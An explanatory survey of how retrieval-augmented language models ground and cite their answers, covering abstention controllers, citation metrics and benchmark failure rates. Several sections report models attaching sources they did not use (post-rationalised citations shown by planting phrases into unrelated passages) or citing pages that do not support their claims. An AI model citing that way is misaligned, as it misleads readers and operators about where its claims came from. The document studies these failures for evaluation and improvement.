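SRCoT, published by Broszio and colleagues in October 2026, puts the rules in the program around the model without changing the model's weights. It combines a self-reflection loop with a record of the evidence for each claim. It is intended for settings such as emergency medicine, where generally sound advice can be wrong locally because an ambulance carries different drugs or a crew member isn't authorized to give a particular drug.

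The program keeps four kinds of information in separate files, so that every retrieved passage has a label showing where it came from.

| Store | Contents in the emergency example | How the answer may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Equipment, staff roles, transport times | As limits on what the answer can recommend |
| Knowledge | General medical background | As information that local procedures can override |
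| Experience | Lessons from earlier cases, common oversights | As a prompt for further checks, never as evidence |
| Memory | Patient data, messages and actions in the current case | As the source for facts about the case |

This separation provides a rule of the kind needed for the conflict between the archive and the leaflet: a local procedure takes precedence over a general text when the two disagree. The rule works only if the program can recognise a local procedure. In one published trace, the local drug protocol has a label from the knowledge store, although that store has no binding authority in the description of the emergency example.

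A full run goes through these steps:

1. The program searches the stores and gives the model the passages with their labels.
2. The model writes a draft and a list of gaps. It must write "not specified" wherever the passages lack a value, and it turns important gaps into follow-up questions.
3. The program can use these questions for a second search. The model then revises the draft with the new passages.
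4. In an optional step, a judge model splits the draft into claims, searches for evidence for each one and saves the matches in a claim-evidence map. It also lists missing critical facts and flags warning words such as "contraindication", a reason not to give a treatment.
5. A controller, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, chooses what happens next.

| What the controller finds | What it does |
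|---|---|
| The claims have evidence and the answer respects the local limits | Finishes |
| A claim lacks evidence | Searches again with a more specific query |
| The search has found new passages | Has the model revise the draft |
| Critical facts are still missing | Asks a person or abstains |

In a simulation of emergency operations in Munich, Broszio and colleagues recorded in the log that a patient felt nauseous, then asked what the crew could do. The system found the local protocol for dimenhydrinate, a drug against nausea. It then ran a second query for the patient's age and any allergies or other reasons to avoid the drug. The judge listed the age and medical history as missing critical facts, which gave the controller grounds to withhold a recommendation.

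With earlier prompts, the system could make a dangerous error in the same situation by assuming there were no contraindications because the log didn't mention any. A blank field in a patient record may mean that nobody asked, so the system has to distinguish "no known allergies" from "allergies not recorded". Broszio and colleagues conclude that the instructions must explicitly forbid the system from treating missing information about contraindications as a sign that there are none.

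In simpler cases, the rule about missing values worked as intended. When the system added up the materials used in a simulated incident, the entry for absorbent was cut off after "10 ...", and the model reported the quantity as not specified instead of filling in the rest. For a stroke patient, it asked for the heart rate, temperature, blood glucose, intravenous access and the time when symptoms began, which were all missing from its checklist.

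Other traces contain wrong source labels. When the memory store grew to hundreds of entries, the reports sometimes attributed statements from it inconsistently. The search had found the right material, but the model attached the wrong label while writing. Broszio and colleagues suggest requiring at least one source label in every operational paragraph, which would catch missing labels but not wrong ones. A stricter program could require a short quotation with each label and check that the quoted words occur in the cited entry.

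The controller responds to signals by fixed rules, but it still depends on the model's judgement because the signals come from a judge that can invent or misjudge evidence. If the judge wrongly matches the claim about Reuss to a passage about one of his other bridges, the controller will follow its rules correctly, treat the claim as supported and finish. A reader could at least use the trace to find the passage to question.

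Broszio and colleagues use their cases to show that a person can inspect the drafts, gaps, sources and decisions behind an answer. They did not compare the system with ordinary generation, and they do not claim that it makes fewer false statements. The records can also be inconsistent. For the selected emergency run, the model is listed as gpt-oss-120b in the saved report but as the much smaller gpt-oss-20b in the request file. Someone investigating an error would want to know early on exactly which version of the model ran, but couldn't establish that from the files.

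### When the evidence is too weak to answer

A controller that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. Abdaljalil and colleagues offer an unusually explicit one for scientific claims. The language model that splits a claim into conditions also marks some of them as critical, which means that the claim fails if one of them fails. The support test then labels each condition, and three rules turn the labels into a verdict:

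- If any critical condition is contradicted, the system refutes the claim.
- If every critical condition is supported, it supports the claim.
- In all other cases, it reports that there is not enough information.

The claim that the Velmar Bridge opened in 1931 to a design by Anton Reuss has two critical conditions, the year and the designer. If the only available page gives the year but doesn't mention the designer, the first condition is supported and the second lacks evidence, so the verdict is "not enough information". Abdaljalil and colleagues use a looser rule for yes-or-no questions, where one supported critical condition is enough for a "yes" if no other is contradicted. With the same page, the system would answer "yes" to a question that contains the false name.

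After reaching a verdict, the system decides whether to give it at all. It computes a confidence score from the critical conditions,

$$\text{confidence} = \max_i \left| s_{\text{sup},i} - s_{\text{con},i} \right|,$$

and withholds the verdict if the score is below a chosen threshold. For the bridge, the year might have a support score of 0.97 and a contradiction score of 0.01, and the designer 0.05 and 0.08. The differences are 0.96 and 0.03, so the confidence is 0.96. Because the formula takes the largest difference, strong evidence for the year hides the lack of evidence for the designer. Taking the smallest difference would give 0.03 and make the system abstain. Nor does 0.96 mean a 96% chance of being right, since Abdaljalil and colleagues did not calibrate the scores.

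Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and the error rate, which the paper calls risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. Abstention is useful if the error rate falls as coverage falls, because the system is then withholding mostly wrong answers. Abdaljalil and colleagues measured coverage and error rate on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The table shows results for three of the six models they used to split the claims.

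| Test and model | Error at full coverage | Error at 90% coverage | Error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Flan-T5 | 60.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| SciFact, Mistral Large | 59.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| PubMedQA, Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

On SciFact, withholding a fifth of the verdicts lowered the error rate by about ten percentage points, but half of the remaining verdicts were still wrong. On PubMedQA, the error rate did not fall for any of the six models at 90% or 80% coverage. Abdaljalil and colleagues write that abstention substantially reduces errors at moderate coverage, but on PubMedQA any such reduction would require answering fewer than 80% of the questions.

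They also conclude that abstention matters more than the choice of language model. This is partly due to the experiment's design. The same inference model judged the evidence in every run, so a better language model could write better conditions but could not improve how the evidence was judged.

A more basic problem with the SciFact results is that every claim tested must have been labelled "not enough information". When the researchers switched off the support test, the system defaulted to that verdict every time, and its accuracy rose to 100%. A program that always gave this verdict without reading anything would have scored the same. The full system's error rate of about 60% is therefore how often it found support or contradiction in evidence labelled insufficient. It doesn't show whether the system can recognise a claim that the evidence does support.

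## What a citation does and does not show

A reader may take a link after a claim to show that the source exists, that the source supports the claim, that the claim is true, or that the model drew the claim from the source. Some of these can be true while others are false.

### Four meanings of a citation

Suppose one of the two bridges Reuss did build, in a town upstream, is also named the Velmar Bridge. The table gives four answers about the bridge the user asked about.

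| Claim and citation | Source exists | Source supports claim | Claim is true | Model drew claim from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931", citing a history book that nobody wrote | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Anton Reuss designed it", citing a page the model read about the bridge upstream | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Anton Reuss designed it", citing the tourist leaflet, which the model read | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
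| "It opened in 1931", written from memory, citing an archive page that a search found afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two of these meanings, at least one of the four answers satisfies one and not the other. The page about the other bridge exists and the model used it, but it doesn't support the claim. The leaflet exists, supports the claim and supplied it, but the claim is false. The archive page exists and supports a true claim, but didn't supply it. The claim citing the invented book is true. The only necessary connection is that a source must exist to support or supply a claim.

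Existence is the easiest of the four to check, and older models often failed on it. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), more than 40% of the citations from Claude and Gemini, and 25.5% of ChatGPT's, could not be found on PubMed, a large database of medical papers, though some of those papers may exist elsewhere. A system that can cite only the numbered passages in its input has much less opportunity to invent a source. But a real source can still be the wrong one. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that 88% of the author-and-year references from an ordinary model pointed to the wrong papers.

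Researchers use "faithfulness" for two of the four meanings, which causes confusion. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer faithful if the retrieved passages support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls that support "citation correctness" and reserves "citation faithfulness" for whether the model actually used the cited passage. A high faithfulness score may therefore be no evidence of where the answer came from.

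### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision, the standard measures of citation quality, both measure support. Recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support, and precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both measures for human raters. Soon afterwards, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic versions with ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations.

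ALCE treats each sentence as a statement and uses a natural language inference model as the judge. Let *C* be the set of passages cited for a statement *s*, and let φ(*text*, *s*) be 1 if the judge decides that *s* follows from the text and 0 otherwise. The recall of a statement is 1 if it has at least one citation and

$$\phi(C, s) = 1,$$

where the judge reads all the cited passages together. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

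$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Recall is averaged over statements, and precision is averaged over citations.

The example answer contains five claims. The archive page gives the year the bridge opened and mentions its three arches. Another page dates the town hall to 1930. The leaflet names Reuss but doesn't mention arches or a ferry.

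| Claim | Cited passages | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Velmar Bridge opened in 1931. | Archive page | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Anton Reuss designed the Velmar Bridge. | Leaflet | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| The Velmar Bridge opened a year after the town hall. | Archive page, town hall page | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| The Velmar Bridge has three arches. | Archive page, leaflet | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| The Velmar Bridge replaced a ferry. | Leaflet | 0 | 0 of 1 |

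Citation recall is 4/5, or 80%, and citation precision is 5/7, or about 71%. The third claim needs both of its sources, so both count as precise. The archive page alone supports the fourth claim, so the leaflet is irrelevant there.

The false claim about Reuss receives full credit. If an editor corrected the name to Greta Holm but left out the citation, the answer would be more accurate, but recall would fall to 60% and precision to 67%. The scores would also be the same if the model had written all five claims from memory and attached the sources afterwards, because they don't measure whether the model used the sources.

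In practice, attaching sources afterwards often fails on support as well. On ASQA, ChatGPT's answers were about equally correct whether it wrote from five retrieved passages or from memory, with 40.4% and 38.3% of the expected short answers respectively. Their citations differed much more in how well they supported the answers. Citation recall was 73.6% when ChatGPT wrote from the passages, but only 26.7% when a program added the best-matching passage to each statement written from memory.

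A system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying out the top search result and citing it, whether or not the passage answers the question. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness, measuring correctness against reference answers.

Even as measures of support, the two scores have gaps:

- The judge makes mistakes. It agreed with human raters on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions.
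- Partial support counts for nothing. If a sentence gives the year and the designer, and one source confirms both, a second source that confirms only the year is irrelevant by the definition above.
- The judge, like Self-RAG's support signal, misses contradicting evidence that the answer doesn't cite. *eTracer* (2026) adds that scoring support alone does not separate claims that lack evidence from claims that the evidence contradicts.

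An answer can also mislead when every sentence is well supported. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) examined answers to health questions, including some about disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures. They argue that systems take facts out of context, omit critical sources and reinforce patients' misconceptions. A patient can understand the topic differently than they would have from reading the original page. Recall and precision score only the sentences an answer contains, so they don't penalize it for leaving out a warning.

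### Real evidence about the wrong drug

The kind of mistake illustrated by the page about the other Velmar Bridge also happens in medicine, where it is serious. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the medical AI company Lunit, studies answers that present real clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. For example, a doctor asks about drug X, the search returns a trial of drug Y, and the answer reports the trial's results as if they applied to X. The trial exists and the numbers match the paper, so the answer passes the usual checks for invented facts and citations.

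Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, between 8% and 87% of answers contained it, depending on the model. Medical training did not protect against the error, which appeared in up to 86.7% of answers from models with such training. In a deployed system, the error rate was 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. One likely reason for the higher rate is that less has been published about new drugs, so a search more often returns evidence about older ones.

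When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, this error disappeared. The models still answered when they should have abstained, but they used invented claims instead of borrowed evidence.

The check that caught the error tests whether the cited evidence applies to the drug or disease in the question. It caught 98.7% of the answers with this error, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged had the error. If those figures held for 1,000 answers with an error rate of 7.8%, the check would catch 77 of the 78 answers with the error and wrongly flag about two others. Caruzzo and colleagues report that no existing evaluation framework includes this check.

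Under the four meanings, this is a failure of support, because a careful reader of the trial would not accept the claim about drug X. An automatic support test can miss it if the claim reads "the drug reduced relapses" and the judge is not told which drug the user asked about. Replacing pronouns and vague nouns with full names before the test should help, but a name is not always enough. For the two Velmar Bridges, the claim would also have to identify the town.

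### Testing whether the model used the source

Whether a model used the source it cites is harder to establish. If one model copies 1931 from the archive page and another produces it from memory, both can write the same sentence with the same link. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. They could not observe that effect directly, so they tested whether the citations for an unchanged statement stayed the same when they added irrelevant material to the input, as they should if the cited documents had that effect.

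They used Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. It answered questions that people had typed into a search engine, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The test then provoked post-rationalisation, in which a model writes a claim from memory and attaches a source that happens to agree:

1. Take a short cited phrase from the answer. For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the phrase was "Carl Weathers".
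2. Append the phrase to a passage that the model had not cited for it. In this case, the passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the input.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer, check whether the model cites the altered passage for it.

Command-R+ again named Carl Weathers and cited the Nixon passage alongside its two original sources.

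| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase appeared again | Altered passage cited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is 273 out of 476 altered passages of one kind, counting only tests where the phrase came back. As a share of all 702 tests with such passages, it would be 39%. The 57% is easy to misread as the share of Command-R+'s ordinary citations that were post-rationalised, which the experiment did not measure.

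An altered passage might sometimes support the claim, in which case citing it would be reasonable. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage. The model produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had the originally cited passages instead. The researchers conclude that most altered passages did not contain the claim. The check is fairly weak, though, because even with the original passages, the model failed to reproduce the phrase more than half the time.

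Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each result with the result when nothing was planted. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead.

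The comparison matters because a raw rate can mislead. When Khan and Bhuyan planted phrases in passages the answer already cited for something else, 79% to 90% of those passages appeared somewhere in the new answer's citations. This rate does not show that the planted phrases attracted citations, because all of the passages had already been cited before the planting. For passages that the answer had not cited, the comparison rate is zero, so the whole effect comes from the planted words. The model moved its citation in 14.0% of cases on the question set that Wallat and colleagues used, in 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

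Neither 57% nor 14% is a general rate of post-rationalisation, and the gap between them is probably largely due to the rules of the test. Command-R+ could add the altered passage to a list of sources. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping another. Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases in which the phrase did not reappear.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them three percentage points more often on the web pages. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The reward never depended on which passage the agent cited, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

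A moved citation shows how the model chooses its citations, but not where the answer came from. Command-R+ could have taken Carl Weathers's name from the right passage and then cited every passage that contained it. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the altered passage does contain the words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Evidence from a model's internal activity also suggests that citations depend partly on matching names. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", a decisive signal came from the word "Uganda" in the question, which the model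 had matched with the same word in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive signals.

When Van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved by a factor of 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers barely changed. Citing and answering therefore seem to be at least partly separate processes. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, and they studied one small model, mostly with a single document. But a process that relies on matching names would have trouble distinguishing two bridges that are both called Velmar Bridge.

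### Whether a reader needs actual use

If a reader can open the archive page and see "opened to traffic in May 1931", it may not matter how the model arrived at the year, because the content of the page justifies the claim. People often remember a fact and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody thinks less of the reference for that. Readers can also check whether the page supports the claim, but they can't inspect the model to see whether it actually used the page.

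The planting experiments support this side more than Khan and Bhuyan suggest. They write that a reader who opens the altered passage will find the claim's wording and be reassured. A careless reader might be, but a careful one would see that a page about Nixon's speech with "Carl Weathers" added at the end does not establish who played Apollo Creed. Most of the citations that the experiments expose would fail an ordinary check of whether the passage supports the claim.

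Readers don't open every link. They may check two citations out of ten and trust the rest, or trust an answer because its sources are reputable. That trust is justified only if the sources shaped the answer. If the model wrote everything from memory, the quality of the sources is weak evidence for the claims nobody checked. Wallat and colleagues make a similar argument about law and medicine, where the documents are so complex that simply checking whether they support a claim may not be enough.

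Whether a model used its sources to form an answer also affects which sources the reader sees. If it drafts a claim first and then searches for support, the search favours pages that repeat the claim, so the reader may see only the leaflet and have no sign that better evidence was available. If the town later corrects an error in its archive, an answer drawn from the archive will change too, but an answer from memory may not.

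If a reader will check a single claim against a short passage and consider whether the source is reliable, it is enough for the passage to support the claim. Whether the model actually used the source matters for claims that nobody will check, and for operators who need to know whether the system will follow new documents. Wallat and colleagues suggest listing "model memory" as a source when a claim came from there, which would help both readers and operators. But the model would have to report correctly where its claims come from, and its ability to do so is in doubt.

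### Measuring how far an answer depends on its source

One way to estimate dependence is to look at the model's own calculations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) introduced MIRAGE, an early method of this kind for answers based on retrieved documents. MIRAGE finds the words in an answer that are sensitive to the documents, then traces each one back to the words in the documents that influenced it most. Suppose the probability of "Holm" is 2% without the archive page and 90% with it. MIRAGE would mark "Holm" as dependent on the page, then find the sentence responsible by using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each input word would affect the result. If "1931" had a probability of 95% either way, MIRAGE would not attribute it to the page.

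Later methods use other internal signals. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) scores each sentence of a clinical summary by the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next. In one example, a supported sentence scored 0.027 and two partly supported ones scored 0.023 and 0.020. The supported sentence scored highest, as it should, but the differences are so small that a threshold would have to be set very carefully. All such methods need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems don't have.

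The German company Aleph Alpha measures dependence from behaviour instead, and trains the model to increase it. Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations* describes a game with three roles, Arthur, Merlin and Morgana. The names come from a type of proof system in which a verifier must accept good evidence and resist deception. Arthur is the language model the company wants to deploy. Merlin gives Arthur a version of the document that keeps the decisive evidence, and Morgana gives it a version with that evidence removed. For the bridge, Merlin would keep the sentence about Greta Holm's plans, while Morgana would remove only that sentence.

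Merlin and Morgana are procedures, not trained models. To rank a document's sentences by importance, a program hides each one in turn and measures how much Arthur's probability for the correct answer falls. Merlin hides the least important sentences and Morgana hides the most important. Arthur is then trained to answer from the original document and Merlin's version, and to abstain on Morgana's, with no label showing which version it has. It therefore can't succeed by always guessing, which fails on Morgana's versions, or by always abstaining, which fails on Merlin's. The program repeats the ranking at every step, so Morgana always removes the evidence the current model relies on.

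Two test results then give a lower bound on dependence. Completeness is how often Arthur answers correctly with Merlin's version, and soundness is how often it abstains with Morgana's. If Arthur names Holm after the sentence about Holm has gone, that counts as a failure even though the name is right, because the answer must have come from somewhere else. The two kinds of failure combine into one error rate, ε, and the information that must have come from the document is at least

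$$1 - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

The 1 stands for one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and *H* is the uncertainty the errors leave. An error rate of 5% gives a bound of 0.71 bits, 10% gives 0.53 and 25% gives 0.19. Aleph Alpha calculates its grounding score on questions the model answers correctly anyway, so that the score doesn't mix dependence with general ability.

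After training, the score was between 0.55 and 0.6 in five of six test settings, which corresponds to a combined error rate of about 8% to 9%. A score of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of the sentences came from the documents. The score is calculated from rates over a whole test set, so it cannot show whether a particular answer used its source, although Parcalabescu suggests that such a number applies to a single answer. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, the method reduced wrong answers by 18 to 20 percentage points when the evidence was insufficient, without lowering accuracy on the original documents.

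The bound also doesn't show how the answer depends on the evidence. A model could learn to check whether the page names a designer and then write the name it remembers. It would pass both tests, because it answers when the evidence is present and abstains when it is missing. Ruling this out requires changing the evidence instead of removing it, for instance by replacing Holm with an invented name and checking whether the model gives that name. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* used a test of this type, with 15 false medical statements such as reversed age thresholds. A model that passes such a test will also repeat the leaflet's mistake, because it follows the source even when the source is wrong.

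Aleph Alpha tested its training method on a realistic task using the case file for a hydrogen pipeline. Each of 100 questions asked whether the project met a legal condition, and the file did not settle 22 of them. A model with 30 billion parameters identified 20 of those 22 as unsettled after the training, and 11 without it. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 16 and the newer Opus 5 identified 6. This was a small test by the company that developed the method, and each system answered each question once.

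One of the 22 questions was whether the project qualified for an exemption from nature-protection rules. The file mentioned a public interest in hydrogen pipelines generally but did not establish that this exemption was necessary. The trained model correctly declined to decide, partly on the grounds that the file did not show anyone had applied for an exemption. However, the file contained an application for one of the protected areas.

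## How well the citations of current systems hold up

Access to sources usually makes a model's answers better grounded, but even with web search, current systems often cite pages that do not support their claims. Tests of the same model with and without sources show the size of the benefit most clearly.

### The same model with and without sources

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without web search, on difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the models were instructed to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model took up to five claims from each answer and looked for the cited sources. A claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, the whole answer failed if it relied on a nonexistent package or function.

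| Failure rate | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

On average, search halved Claude's failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude did slightly worse on programming. These failure rates are much higher than a typical user would see, partly because half of the research questions came from papers that other papers had cited only 5 to 30 times.

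A true claim still fails if its reference is wrong, and without search, a model has to cite from memory. On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But even with search, the source did not support the content of 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. In one such error, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

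Claude's rate may be lower partly because it cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT-5.2 found more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones.

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking roughly 120 claims. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. Any single rate could therefore be off by several points, but an error of that size would not explain the large drops on research and medicine.

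Error rates reported by developers can be far lower. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of the model, without browsing, had error rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two parts of LongFact, a test of long factual answers, and 3.7% on FActScore, a similar test. With browsing, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%. Fan and colleagues point out that such tests mostly cover topics that are well documented on the web. The tests also count wrong claims, whereas *HalluHard* counts claims that their own citations do not support. On real ChatGPT conversations with browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error.

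Poor sources can make answers worse. Zhang, Liu and Murai (2026), in *PubMed Reasoner*, describe a system that answers medical questions from PubMed and applies self-reflection to the search instead of the finished answer. It works in three stages:

1. The model proposes subject headings and combines them into a query. It then reads the titles and abstracts that come back and checks whether each heading covers the topic, returns relevant articles and adds something the other headings do not. It revises the query accordingly.
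2. The model reads the articles in small batches, extracts passages that bear on the question, and stops once it judges the evidence sufficient.
3. It summarises the evidence article by article and writes an answer with citations.

The table gives the share of right answers on PubMedQA and on a set of clinical knowledge questions.

| Method | PubMedQA, GPT-4o | PubMedQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Clinical, GPT-4o | Clinical, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
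|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 75.2% | 75.6% | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| One search, then answer | 73.3% | 72.3% | 58.3% | 58.9% |
| Search, then review the answer | 77.1% | 77.1% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| PubMed Reasoner | 78.3% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 61.4% |

A single unrefined search lowered accuracy in all four columns. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weakly relevant articles in the model's input. When they removed the query check from the Gemini version, accuracy on PubMedQA fell to 75.6%, the same as with no search. The share of answers that cited at least one passage the system had accepted as relevant evidence fell from 82.6% to 64.5%.

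PubMed Reasoner's gains in accuracy are small, and the comparison with GPT-4o is less controlled than the one with Gemini because the figure for GPT-4o without search comes from a public leaderboard. A stronger argument for the method is that it gives readers articles they can open. It also needed about 42% fewer model calls on PubMedQA than the system that reviewed its own finished answers. But the study did not count unsupported claims. A judge model rated the explanations, preferring PubMed Reasoner's evidence to that of Gemini without search in 55.4% of pairs and Gemini's in 40.8%.

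How much search helps also depends on the model. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested whether models could detect, locate and correct false statements. Web search improved all three, but strong models gained little, and weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. Scores on FACTS, a Google benchmark, show a similar pattern. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The memory and search parts of FACTS use different questions, though, so the differences between these scores don't isolate the effect of search.

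The product built around a model may matter too. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gave three tools the same documents and questions. It found unsupported content in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages in the user's documents, compared with 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. With so few answers, the gap could be due to chance.

### Links that work and claims that fail

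In early 2025, many AI search tools often failed to link to the right page. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to an error page. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

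The task was unusual, since few people paste in an excerpt to find its source, and each query ran only once. However, the task was easy for ordinary software, because the researchers had chosen excerpts for which a standard Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

By 2026, broken links were much rarer, and the main problem was what the linked pages contained. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used 130 research questions to test 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to links, fetched the linked pages and checked whether each link worked. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported it. The table shows 8 of the 14 models.

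| Model | Produced a cited report | Link worked | Page on topic | Page supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
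| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Support ranged from 24% to 77%. A reader who only checks that a link opens or that the page is on the right subject would therefore miss most of the failures. Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below Opus 4.5, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 came second overall.

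All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, but a test of somewhat newer models also found large gaps. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested how well seven research agents could find papers published before 2005 on how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein, and extract the measurements. The most accurate agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, got 39.9% of the values right. No agent found more than about half of the papers on an expert's list. Access was part of the difficulty, since 37% of the real papers the agents cited were not publicly available.

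A system may also fail to use a correct source that is available on the web. The charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it published articles about them.

### What the support score measures

Onweller and colleagues use the name "factual accuracy" for their last measure, which scores whether the cited page supports a claim. The judge gives a claim 1 if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. A true claim with the wrong link scores 0, the same as a false one, so the figures do not mean that 23% to 76% of the claims were wrong.

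Another evaluation, *CompareDR* (2026), keeps these cases apart. Its judge must label each citation as supporting the claim, partly supporting it, contradicting it or providing too little material. Failing to obtain a page does not count as contradiction. The judge also decides separately whether the claim is true, using all the evidence available, but may not use the extra evidence to excuse a bad citation. In the bridge example, a correct claim about Greta Holm with a link to the tourist leaflet would fail the citation test but pass the truth test.

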